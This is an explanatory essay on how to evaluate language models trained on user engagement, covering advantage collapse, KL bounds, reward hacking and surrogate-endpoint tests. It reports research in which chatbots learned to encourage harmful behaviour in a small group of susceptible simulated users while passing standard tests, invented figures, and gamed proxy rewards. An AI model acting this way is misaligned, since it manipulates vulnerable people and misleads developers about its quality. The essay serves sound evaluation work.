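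Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's in 200 conversations, and GPT-3.5 checked them for specific problems. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the new version won minus the percentage it lost:

| Signal the classifier predicted | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
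| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| User writes at least 5 words, joyfully | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

Selecting for any reply produced the largest share of controversial messages and no gain in preference. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages but raised the share of off-topic questions from 3% to 8%, which a developer checking only for hostility would have missed.

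Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 200 replies per version, the rise in unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5% means seven more messages, which is well within the margin of error. The rise in controversial messages from 17% to 24.5% falls just short of the usual significance threshold. The fall from 17% to 8.5% is clearer, at about 2.6 standard errors.

The version that selected for long replies had the largest lead in the human comparisons but may have been less friendly. People can prefer a version on average even if it treats some users worse, so a win rate can't replace the targeted checks. The developer should also match those checks to the engagement signal, testing for provocation in a model trained on replies and for flattery and needless goodbyes in one trained on hearts.

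### Harm to a small group of users

Some harms affect so few users that even a targeted check on a random sample can miss them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users who discussed personal problems. In one experiment, only 2% of the users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from notes about their character and encouraged such behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were about the same as before training.

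An experiment with simulated users can't show how common this is in real products, but it shows what a sample must be able to detect. A random sample of 200 conversations would include about four from the susceptible group. If three of those four went badly, the overall rate of harm would be 1.5%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. A sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including nobody from the group.

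To measure harm to susceptible users, the developer can sample their conversations separately. If the chatbot gives harmful advice to three-quarters of these users, 200 of their conversations would contain about 150 cases. The developer can report the rate for this group alongside the overall rate, which should weight each group by its share of users.

Developers usually don't know in advance which users are susceptible. One way to find out is to keep the user's message the same and change only the notes about the user that the model receives. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a man admits that he has been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot told him to explore the causes of his anger, but when they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance. Testing many pairs of notes that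 differ in the user's age, loneliness or trust in the chatbot could reveal a susceptible group that a random sample would miss.

### Invented figures in social media posts

El and Zou ran a targeted check on a task similar to the Bluesky one. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write posts about news articles, and instructed them to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of posts, and the models learned from the winning posts and the audience's comments.

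El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new articles. GPT-4o checked each post for numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the article, which they call disinformation. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the figure at 80. The definition doesn't cover false statements without numbers.

| Model | Audience chose trained model's post | Disinformation before training | Disinformation after training |
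|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract gives only the Qwen result, a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The increase in disinformation amounts to about three more posts per hundred. For Llama, engagement rose and disinformation fell.

El and Zou also tried a simpler training method that ignored the audience's comments, and a second audience defined by age, income and similar traits. The audience preferred the trained model's posts in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, but disinformation rose in only three, all with Qwen, and fell in the other five. So training for engagement can make a model invent more figures, but it usually didn't in this experiment.

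Chance probably explains some of the change in disinformation rates. The untrained Qwen model's rate was 1.66% in the first audience's experiments and 2.70% in the second's, although neither audience had influenced it. Untrained Llama's rates were 7.78% and 5.86%, a difference almost as large as the drop after training. The paper's standard deviations come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't measure how much the rate would vary if the models wrote new posts.

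The simulated audience is another limitation. One model played every character, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so their choices may all have reflected that model's preferences. The characters saw the posts but not the articles, so they had little chance of noticing an invented number. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. Their only test with people used sales pitches, so it can't confirm the gain for social media posts.

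GPT-4o's errors could also change the result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its sensitivity was 0.9 and its specificity 0.99 on all of Qwen's posts. The corrected rates would be

before training: (0.0166 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.7%

after training: (0.0479 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 4.3%

Suppose the trained model mentions more figures, which gives GPT-4o more opportunities for false alarms. If GPT-4o's specificity on those posts were 0.97, the corrected rate after training would be only 2.1%. If it were 0.958, the corrected rate would be 0.7%, and the whole increase would be false alarms.

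For this check, El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human labels on only 20 posts. GPT-4o matched the human labels on nine of ten positive posts and nine of ten negative ones. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9, the corrected rate before training would be about −10%, which is impossible. With one error in ten negative posts, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

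The measured rates narrow down GPT-4o's specificity more than the 20 posts do. GPT-4o flagged only 1.66% of the untrained model's posts, so its specificity on them was at least about 98.3%. By the same reasoning, its specificity on the trained model's posts was at least about 95.2%. The increase would disappear at 95.8%, just above that minimum, so the published figures can't rule out that explanation, though it would require GPT-4o to make about four times as many false alarms on the trained model's posts.

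One person could check the flagged posts by hand in a day or two. The measured rates correspond to about 17 flagged posts before training and 49 after, and the checker would compare all 66 with their articles without knowing which model wrote them. This would show how many of the flags were false alarms. To estimate how many invented figures GPT-4o had missed, the checker would also need to read a few hundred unflagged posts from each model, because even one missed case in every 200 would add about five to each model's total.

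## What stability metrics show and what they miss

Developers who report better quality often report stability too. Krishnan and Evans, for example, give Walter a "training stability" of 98%. The word can mean at least four things:

| Kind of stability | How to measure it | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth training | Track the loss, the rewards and the distance from the reference policy at each step | Numerical breakdown and sudden jumps in behaviour |
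| Consistency | Have one finished model write several posts about each of many articles | An average that hides erratic posts or a few terrible topics |
| Repeatability | Train again with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training | A lucky run |
| Persistence | Evaluate again months later, on new articles | A gain that depended on one period's news, readers or raters |

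None of these measures quality. A model that writes the same false post every time, from every seed, all year round is perfectly stable.

### How Walter's training collapsed

Krishnan and Evans's first training run lasted 347 steps. They published the rewards for two of its groups of eight posts:

| Steps | Rewards, lowest first | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–80 | 0.21, 0.33, 0.35, 0.37 (twice), 0.39, 0.41, 0.48 | 0.364 | 0.072 |
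| 80–100 | 0.35 (five times), 0.37, 0.38 (twice) | 0.360 | 0.013 |

The posts became more alike during training, but the average reward barely moved, so a developer watching only that metric would have seen a steady run. After step 100, all eight posts were identical, typically the article's headline followed by its link, and Walter learned almost nothing in the remaining 70% of the run.

The reason lies in the comparison within each group. The formula for a post's score relative to its group, called its advantage, is

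A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the post's reward, μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the early group, the best post has an advantage of (0.48 − 0.364) / 0.072 = 1.6. In the later group, the best posts have an advantage of (0.38 − 0.36) / 0.013 = 1.5, almost as large, even though their rewards are only 0.02 above the group mean, compared with 0.12 in the early group.

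*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun et al., 2026) shows that the squared advantages in a group of G outputs add up to Gσ² / (σ + ε)². If ε is 10⁻⁸, the value Walter's later versions use, the total is 8 for both groups above. It stays close to 8 until σ is nearly as small as ε, then drops to zero. A collapse therefore cannot be predicted from the size of the advantages.

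Once the eight posts are identical, every r equals μ and every advantage is zero. Each update is the sum, over the eight posts, of the post's advantage times the change that would make that post more likely, so the update is also zero. Random noise in the rewards could make individual advantages nonzero, but they would still add up to zero, and the change is the same for every identical post, so the update would still be zero. Unless some other penalty moves the policy, it can change only if it writes a different post, which it has stopped doing.

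Walter probably settled on a headline with a link because that format reliably avoided penalties, so training made it more common until it had replaced everything else. Walter then stayed there because identical posts produce no gradient. Krishnan and Evans suggest instead that the model discovered this and treated it as safe, but nothing in the reward favours a zero gradient.

When every answer in a batch earns the same reward, the model gets no usable training signal, but the charts look like success. The average reward holds steady, its spread vanishes, and the loss, the number that training minimises, settles down as its terms cancel. In mathematics training, He and colleagues found that 28% to 45% of batches had no usable signal because the answers were either all right or all wrong, yet the loss and accuracy curves looked normal. The spread is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish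 a model that always succeeds from one that always fails.

The share of groups with no spread in their rewards is still a useful warning about training. Across 245 configurations, its early value explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the threshold for low spread has to suit the rewards. The alarm in Krishnan and Evans's implementation guide reports a collapse when the variance of the rewards is below 0.01 and a diversity score is below 0.1. The healthy group's variance is 0.072², or about 0.005, so the first condition is already met when training is going well, and the alarm depends entirely on the diversity score.

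Later versions of Walter also clip advantages to between −3 and 3, which Krishnan and Evans credit with improving stability. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65, so the clipping never takes effect.

### Penalties that taught Walter to repeat its prompt

Krishnan and Evans responded to the identical posts by penalizing posts that were too similar to others in the group. Walter then started repeating lines within a post, such as "Use the power of AI to create the future". They added penalties for repeated phrases and patterns to the existing ones for copying the prompt and for empty posts. Together these could subtract 0.85 from a post's reward, which was typically between 0.1 and 0.8. Walter then began copying its prompt, and eventually produced its own standing instructions, beginning "You are an AI assistant".

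Copying the prompt carried a penalty too, but the advantage formula only compares posts within a group. Suppose seven posts each break several rules and get a reward of −0.5, while the eighth copies the prompt and gets −0.3. The mean is −0.475 and the standard deviation is 0.066, so the copied prompt has an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Training then makes copying more likely, and the average reward climbs smoothly from −0.475 to −0.3 as copying spreads.

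Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and reworded the instructions. They recommend that stacked penalties never exceed half of a typical positive reward, which would be at most 0.4 here, but their recommended settings allow 0.65. Their reduced total of 0.85, down from 2.8, also exceeds that limit, and they give 0.85 both as the total that caused the problem and as the one that solved it.

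### What distance from the reference policy guarantees

KL divergence would have shown Walter's collapse. If a policy always writes the same post, its divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/q), where q is the chance that the reference policy writes it. If q is one in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9. Later versions of Walter penalise any divergence above 0.01.

A small KL divergence from the starting model limits how much training can have changed the output. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of any kind of output can't have risen or fallen by more than √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.01, this limit is 7 percentage points, so training can't have raised the share of false posts from 5% to 15%, or the share of accurate posts by more than 7 points. The limit holds only if the developer measures divergence over whole posts. If 0.01 is the average per token, the divergence for a 150-token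 post could reach 1.5, which raises the limit to 87 points.

A reference policy is also a poor anchor if its output is badly written. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how a strong penalty for diverging from the reference keeps the new policy close to a weak model, while a lighter penalty lets it exploit mistakes in the reward.

Even a tiny divergence may not limit how much the policy gains from those mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed rewards, in which extreme values are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of about t with probability 1/t², and training makes that reward just common enough to add 10 to the average:

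| Extreme reward | Frequency before training | Frequency after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |

In the last row, 9,999 out of 10,000 posts are the same as before. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward rather than from excellent posts, the average reward has risen sharply while the average quality hasn't changed, and the divergence is close to zero.

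This may be uncommon with trained reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. A reward with an upper limit also prevents it, and Walter's rescaled reward can't go above 1. But the alternative formula in Krishnan and Evans's guide has no upper limit, so a single viral post with a net score of 5,000 would have a weight of 50.5.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty eventually improves quality without limit. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. For engagement, the errors almost certainly depend on quality, since a claim can attract replies because it is false.

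Chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure of distance than KL divergence. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot control, cites work showing that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. Chi-squared divergence squares the change in each output's probability and divides by the original probability, so it rises sharply when a very rare output becomes uncommon. It is about 100 in all three rows of the table.

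*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that watching KL divergence alongside the reward doesn't reveal ordinary over-optimisation. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about small-scale training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Consistency within and between articles

After a collapse like Walter's, developers often start tracking entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's outputs are. Low entropy isn't always bad, because a model that has learned a task may have good reason to give similar answers. High entropy isn't always good either. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained agents on tasks such as planning and web navigation, and found that their reasoning could stay varied while ignoring the task in front of them. They split the total variety of outputs into two parts:

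total entropy = dependence on the input + entropy for a given input

Suppose a model writes about four articles. If it picks one of four stock posts at random, whatever the article, the total entropy is 2 bits and none of it depends on the article. If it writes one fixed post for each article, the total is again 2 bits, but all of it depends on the article. Walter's failures fit into the same scheme:

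| | Posts depend on the article | Posts ignore the article |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about one article vary | Walter's early training | Interchangeable posts, such as "You won't believe this!" in many wordings |
| Posts about one article are the same | The headline and link | The repeated instructions |

Wang and colleagues measure how much a model's reasoning depends on its input by testing whether the model can match a piece of reasoning to the prompt that produced it, out of 64 prompts. Guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time. One such measure correlated at 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. But Walter's headlines would score almost perfectly on such a test, because a headline identifies its article. Posts can also be false even when they are varied and clearly belong to their articles.

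Repeated sampling becomes more informative when people check the posts for errors. A model that makes a mistake in a random 10% of its posts would have the same error rate as one that is always wrong about 10% of articles and always right about the rest. With eight posts per article, the first model would make at least one mistake on about 57% of articles and the second on 10%. Generating another post would usually fix the first model's mistakes but never the second's.

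Some changes in style don't show up in the rewards. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text before their reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. This happened because the chatbot imitated earlier messages in the conversation. A developer has to count such features in the outputs.

### Training the model again

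Repeating the training with new seeds can change the conclusion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to improve a model's accuracy on Greek reasoning problems and built five more sets of training data. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain, and more than twice the usual margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions.

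The spread in results depends on what the developer measures and on the training. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, so that result was consistent even though their accuracy was not. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, but all three started from the same partly trained model, so the scores don't include any variation from the earlier stage.

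How much this matters depends on the claim. If a company says that one model writes more accurate posts, it can test that model and ignore the runs it never released. If it says that training on engagement makes posts more accurate, testing one model gives it only one example of that training, no matter how many posts people rate. Krishnan and Evans make a claim about their method, and the settings they list for reproducing it include a single seed, 42.

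*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in a simple game world, trained each design with 30 seeds and separated the variation between seeds from the variation between test levels and between repeated attempts. The same approach works for posts. The earlier evaluation, with 200 articles and three raters per article, had a standard error of 0.06 points on a five-point scale. If the true gain varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a claim about the method based on one training run has a standard error of √(0.06² + 0.1²) = 0.12, and rating more articles cannot bring it below 0.1. Dividing the 200 articles among four training runs lowers it to 0.08 with the same 600 ratings.

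Testing only a few seeds can still miss an occasional collapse. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 73% chance that three runs will include no collapse. Reporting every run separately at least reveals any bad run that an average could hide.

### When the evaluator goes out of date

Checking whether a gain lasts requires an evaluator that still works at the later date. Nie and colleagues tested their reward models on preferences that annotators had given in four batches between September and December 2024. In the static batches, annotators judged replies in recorded conversations, while in the interactive ones they chatted with the character themselves. The table compares the September reward model with the one that had most recently learned from each batch:

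| Test batch | September model, static | Retrained model, static | September model, interactive | Retrained model, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | | 60.8% | |
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.8% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 57.5% | 74.2% | 51.3% | 66.9% |

Across all the reward models, accuracy on later batches was 55% to 62% for static data and 50% to 55% for interactive data until retraining. Guessing would score 50%. In the experiment with three annotators per pair, a reward model with no preference training scored 59% on single judgements. The data were different, but the comparison suggests that a reward model only a month old may be of little use for judging the newest replies.

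The September model lost most of its accuracy by October and then stayed level. A slow drift in people's tastes should have made it steadily worse, so each batch seems to have differed from September's in its own way. Nie and colleagues were releasing new chatbots during these months, so part of the change was probably in the replies.

This makes a flat score over time hard to interpret. If a developer uses the same reward model in January and June, the score may hold steady because the reward model can't detect what has changed. If the developer retrains the reward model in between, the two scores aren't directly comparable. The developer can address this by saving January's posts, scoring them again in June with the new reward model, and collecting human ratings of both sets.

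Walter's reward can go out of date too, because it compares new posts with a collection of old ones. Readers could tire of a style that was popular when Krishnan and Evans gathered the collection, but the reward for imitating it would stay the same. They list consistency over time among their planned evaluations.

### What to report

For the Bluesky claim, the developer should train several models with different seeds and publish the result of each, including any that collapsed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs needed to compare two training methods. Adapted to a comparison with one fixed reference policy, it is

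n = ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference to detect, and 1.28 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting it. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a five-point gain takes about eight runs. With the one-point spread in *MLToolBench*, a single run would be enough, but the developer needs at least a few runs to know that the spread is small. Krishnan and Evans report that 200 steps of Walter's training took about 20 minutes, so eight such runs would take less than three hours.

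Each finished model then writes several posts about every test article. The report should give the error rate overall and by topic. It should also show how similar the posts about one article are, and how often the same phrases appear in posts about different articles. Including a few complete groups of eight, chosen at random, would let readers see a problem like Walter's headlines for themselves.

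People should also rate posts from several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For a run like Walter's, these might come from steps 0, 50, 100, 200 and 347. If accuracy peaks at step 50 while the reward holds steady until step 347, the reward stopped tracking accuracy early on.

Finally, the developer repeats the comparison about three months later, with both models writing about new articles. Including the reference policy shows whether the news has become harder to summarise. The developer should also mix some posts from the original test, unmarked, among the new ones. If raters now score the old posts lower than before, their standards have changed, and lower ratings for the new posts may not mean that the model has got worse.

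## Testing whether engagement tracks quality

If more engaging posts were reliably better, a developer could train on engagement and skip most of the human ratings. Whether they are better depends on what the developer compares, and people often run together three different questions:

- In an ordinary collection of posts, are the more engaging ones usually better?
- When a change to the model raises engagement, does quality usually rise too?
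- When the change is training on engagement itself, does quality still rise?

Using engagement as a reward is justified only if the answer to the last question is yes, because training can produce posts unlike those in the first two comparisons. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use surrogate endpoints, which are easily measured outcomes such as tumour size, in place of outcomes patients care about, such as survival.

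### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that nobody knew whether this reduced the risk of death. The trial recruited patients with at least six extra beats an hour and tried the drugs on them. If a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, the trial then randomly assigned that patient to take the drug or a placebo.

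Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also did harm that didn't show up in the count of extra heartbeats. Engagement training could similarly make posts more popular in a way that also makes them worse.

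### Prentice's criteria and evidence from many trials

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard. An outcome counts as a surrogate only if a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. Researchers usually turn this into four conditions. With training as the treatment, engagement as the surrogate and quality as the true endpoint, they are:

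1. Training changes quality.
2. Training changes engagement.
3. Engagement and quality are associated.
4. Among posts with the same engagement, quality doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

The heart drugs failed the fourth condition because patients taking them were in more danger than patients on placebo with the same number of extra heartbeats. To check this condition for a model, a developer can pair each post from the trained model with one from the reference policy that received the same engagement, and have people rate both. If the trained model's posts are rated worse, training has lowered quality in a way that engagement doesn't measure.

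Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to software for such analyses, notes that a single trial usually has too little data to verify the fourth condition. A small study often finds no significant difference even when a real one exists. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that the conditions don't prove causation, because something else may affect both outcomes. For example, an important news story may attract both more likes and more careful writing.

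Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, proposed reporting two numbers instead. The adjusted association is the correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint across individuals, after allowing for treatment. The relative effect is

relative effect = effect of treatment on the true endpoint / effect of treatment on the surrogate

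The adjusted association is individual-level evidence, which helps a doctor predict what will happen to a patient but doesn't show what a drug will do. A trial gives one relative effect, and a new drug may have a different one. Statisticians therefore look for trial-level evidence by comparing many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the true endpoint more.

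Technology companies can get something similar from past A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses such tests to find the combination of short-term metrics that best stands in for a long-term outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) explains that combining more short-term measures can make Prentice's fourth condition more plausible, because together they capture more of the treatment's effect. But adding replies and return visits to likes won't help if readers can't tell that a figure is wrong. Past tests can also show whether engagement tracks quality only if the company measured quality in each of them.

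### A worked example

Suppose a post's engagement is q + s and its quality is q − 0.5s. Here q stands for everything that makes a post both better and more popular, and s is sensationalism, which attracts reactions but makes the post worse. In ordinary posts, q and s vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The correlation between engagement and quality is then

(2² − 0.5 × 1²) / (√5 × √4.25) = 0.76

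so the more engaging posts are usually better.

Suppose that training can shift the average q and s by any amounts that satisfy q² + s²/4 = 1. Putting all the effort into q raises it by 1, while putting the same effort into sensationalism raises s by 2. Engagement rises most when a little more effort would add as much through q as through s, which happens when s = 4q. Then q = 0.45 and s = 1.79, so engagement rises by 2.24 and quality falls by 0.45.

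The relative effect is −0.2, although the adjusted association is still 0.76. Training has moved every post by the same amount, so the more engaging posts are still usually the better ones, even within the trained model's output. The matching check does detect the problem, because at any given level of engagement, the trained model's posts are on average 2 points worse than the reference policy's, or about one standard deviation of quality.

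The outcome depends on how easily training can increase sensationalism:

| How far the same effort moves s, compared with q | Change in engagement | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Half as far | +1.12 | +0.78 |
| Equally far | +1.41 | +0.35 |
| Twice as far | +2.24 | −0.45 |
| Three times as far | +3.16 | −1.11 |

Quality falls once the ratio exceeds √2 (about 1.4). The correlation in ordinary posts is 0.76 in every row, so the developer can't use it to determine which row applies.

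Evidence from earlier model changes can mislead in the same way. Suppose the developer's past updates mostly fixed bugs and improved sourcing, so they typically moved q five times as far as s. Changes in engagement and quality would have a correlation of 0.96 across those updates. Training on engagement could still lower quality, because it would move s four times as far as q.

### Correlated proxies

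Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of this gap. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The worked example meets both conditions.

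One of their experiments simulates a road with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which works well for ordinary driving. After training on the proxy, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway speeds up while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly this can go. With both gains in standard deviations, and r as the correlation under the base policy,

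true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The closer the new policy stays to the old one, the more a rise in the proxy guarantees.

In the worked example, training could also raise engagement by 2.24 points, or one standard deviation, by making the reference policy's more engaging posts more common without otherwise changing what it writes. Training with a KL penalty would ideally do this. It raises q by 1.79 and s by 0.45, so quality rises by 1.57. The chi-squared divergence is 1.7, and the formula guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.4 points. When training raises engagement through sensationalism instead, the divergence is 24.8 and the formula does not guarantee any quality gain.

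*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) argues that, under simplifying assumptions, training on a proxy should raise the true reward if the two are positively correlated. This holds for the gentler kind of training, but in practice it may be much easier for a model to make every post more excited than to get more facts right. The paper also warns that raw correlations can mislead if one reward systematically favours certain groups. A developer should therefore compare posts about the same article, so that popular topics don't produce the correlation.

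In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered that score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. But the researchers used the true reward to identify the best penalty strengths, which a developer who measures only engagement can't do.

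### Why quality can rise before it falls

In the worked example, quality falls from the start. It can also rise first, as a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to show. A model can give three possible replies to a prompt:

| Reply | How often the model gives it | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
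| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, because C is so rare. Now suppose the model generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward:

| Replies generated | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.54 |

Mild selection mostly replaces B with A, which improves quality. As selection gets stronger, it picks C more often. A developer who compared only 1 reply with 16 would see a small gain in quality and miss that quality had peaked and was falling.

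Gao and colleagues considered four explanations for the rise and fall in their experiments, taken from earlier work on Goodhart's law. Under the assumptions of their simple model, random noise shrinks the gain but can't cause a fall. A proxy can also reward something that accompanies quality without causing it. For example, informative answers are often long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. A capable policy might also manipulate the proxy deliberately, but they thought their models were too weak to do this. They mostly blamed the fall on replies unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which its scores no longer tracked the true reward.

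More feedback can fix part of this. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues' formula for the true score is

R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. They calculated that retraining the reward model k times along the way, on fresh comparisons, should add β × d × ln k. Aouad and colleagues suggest allowing a KL divergence of about ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

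Both results assume that the feedback comes from the true reward. Fresh likes can teach a reward model to predict likes on new kinds of posts, but they can't correct it when people like posts that are wrong. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is a similar gap between people's labels and what people actually want.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that training on an imperfect proxy doesn't have to make the true reward rise and then fall. For example, adding the same constant to every reward makes them all wrong, but leaves their ranking unchanged and does no harm. Depending on how the proxy's errors relate to what training favours, the true reward may rise throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

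Accuracy can also fall very early in training. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* was trained for 476 steps, but its accuracy on 84 held-out questions had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. At step 45 the KL divergence was only about 0.007, below the limit that Krishnan and Evans set for Walter. Accuracy can fall even when the reward doesn't rise. In a search agent that Verma trained, accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward stayed at 0.50.

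### Tests on individual items

The easiest of the three questions to test is whether more engaging items are better, because the test doesn't require training a model. The developer needs only engagement data and independent ratings for the same items. Two studies include a test close to this one, and both then go further.

*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) assumes that people react differently to good and bad replies. The researchers wrote 30 positive reactions, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and 30 negative ones. A language model calculated how likely each reaction was to follow a given reply. The reply's score is the average log-probability of the positive reactions minus that of the negative ones. Because no real users reacted to the replies, the study tests one model's predictions about users.

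The score, calculated with Llama 3 8B, correctly identified the preferred reply in an average of 66.4% of pairs across eight datasets, where guessing would get 50%. Its average correlation with quality ratings on four other datasets was 0.43. GPT-4 supplied some of the labels. One of the three groups of reactions was about how engaging the reply was, so the score measured more than helpfulness.

The researchers averaged the scores over 865 prompts for each of 30 chatbots, and these averages had a correlation of 0.90 with the chatbots' ratings on Arena. So a signal that is weak on single replies can still rank models well, because random errors average out. A preference for a cheerful tone wouldn't average out, and training can change the tone of every reply.

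Training on the score had mixed results:

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | FLASK rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 28.7% | 3.76 |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 33.2% | 3.72 |
| Qwen2 7B, before training | 29.7% | 3.87 |
| Qwen2 7B, after training | 28.8% | 3.92 |

On each of the first two tests, one model improved and the other got slightly worse. On the third, WildBench, both models won more than half of their comparisons with their old versions. When the researchers first taught the scoring model to write feedback, its accuracy on pairs rose to 71%, and training on its scores improved both models on all three tests. This suggests that a more accurate signal is safer to train on, though the results come from automated judges.

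The other study, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), uses real readers' votes on short stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as better.

They corrected for two of the influences that distort engagement. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the newer story had won. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. These corrections mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule was 65% accurate on the corrected test set, which was lower than the same model's accuracy when trained on about 44,000 corrected pairs.

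The best reward model picked the story with more votes in 78% of test pairs, and the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%. These figures show how well the models predict votes, but not whether votes track quality. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons.

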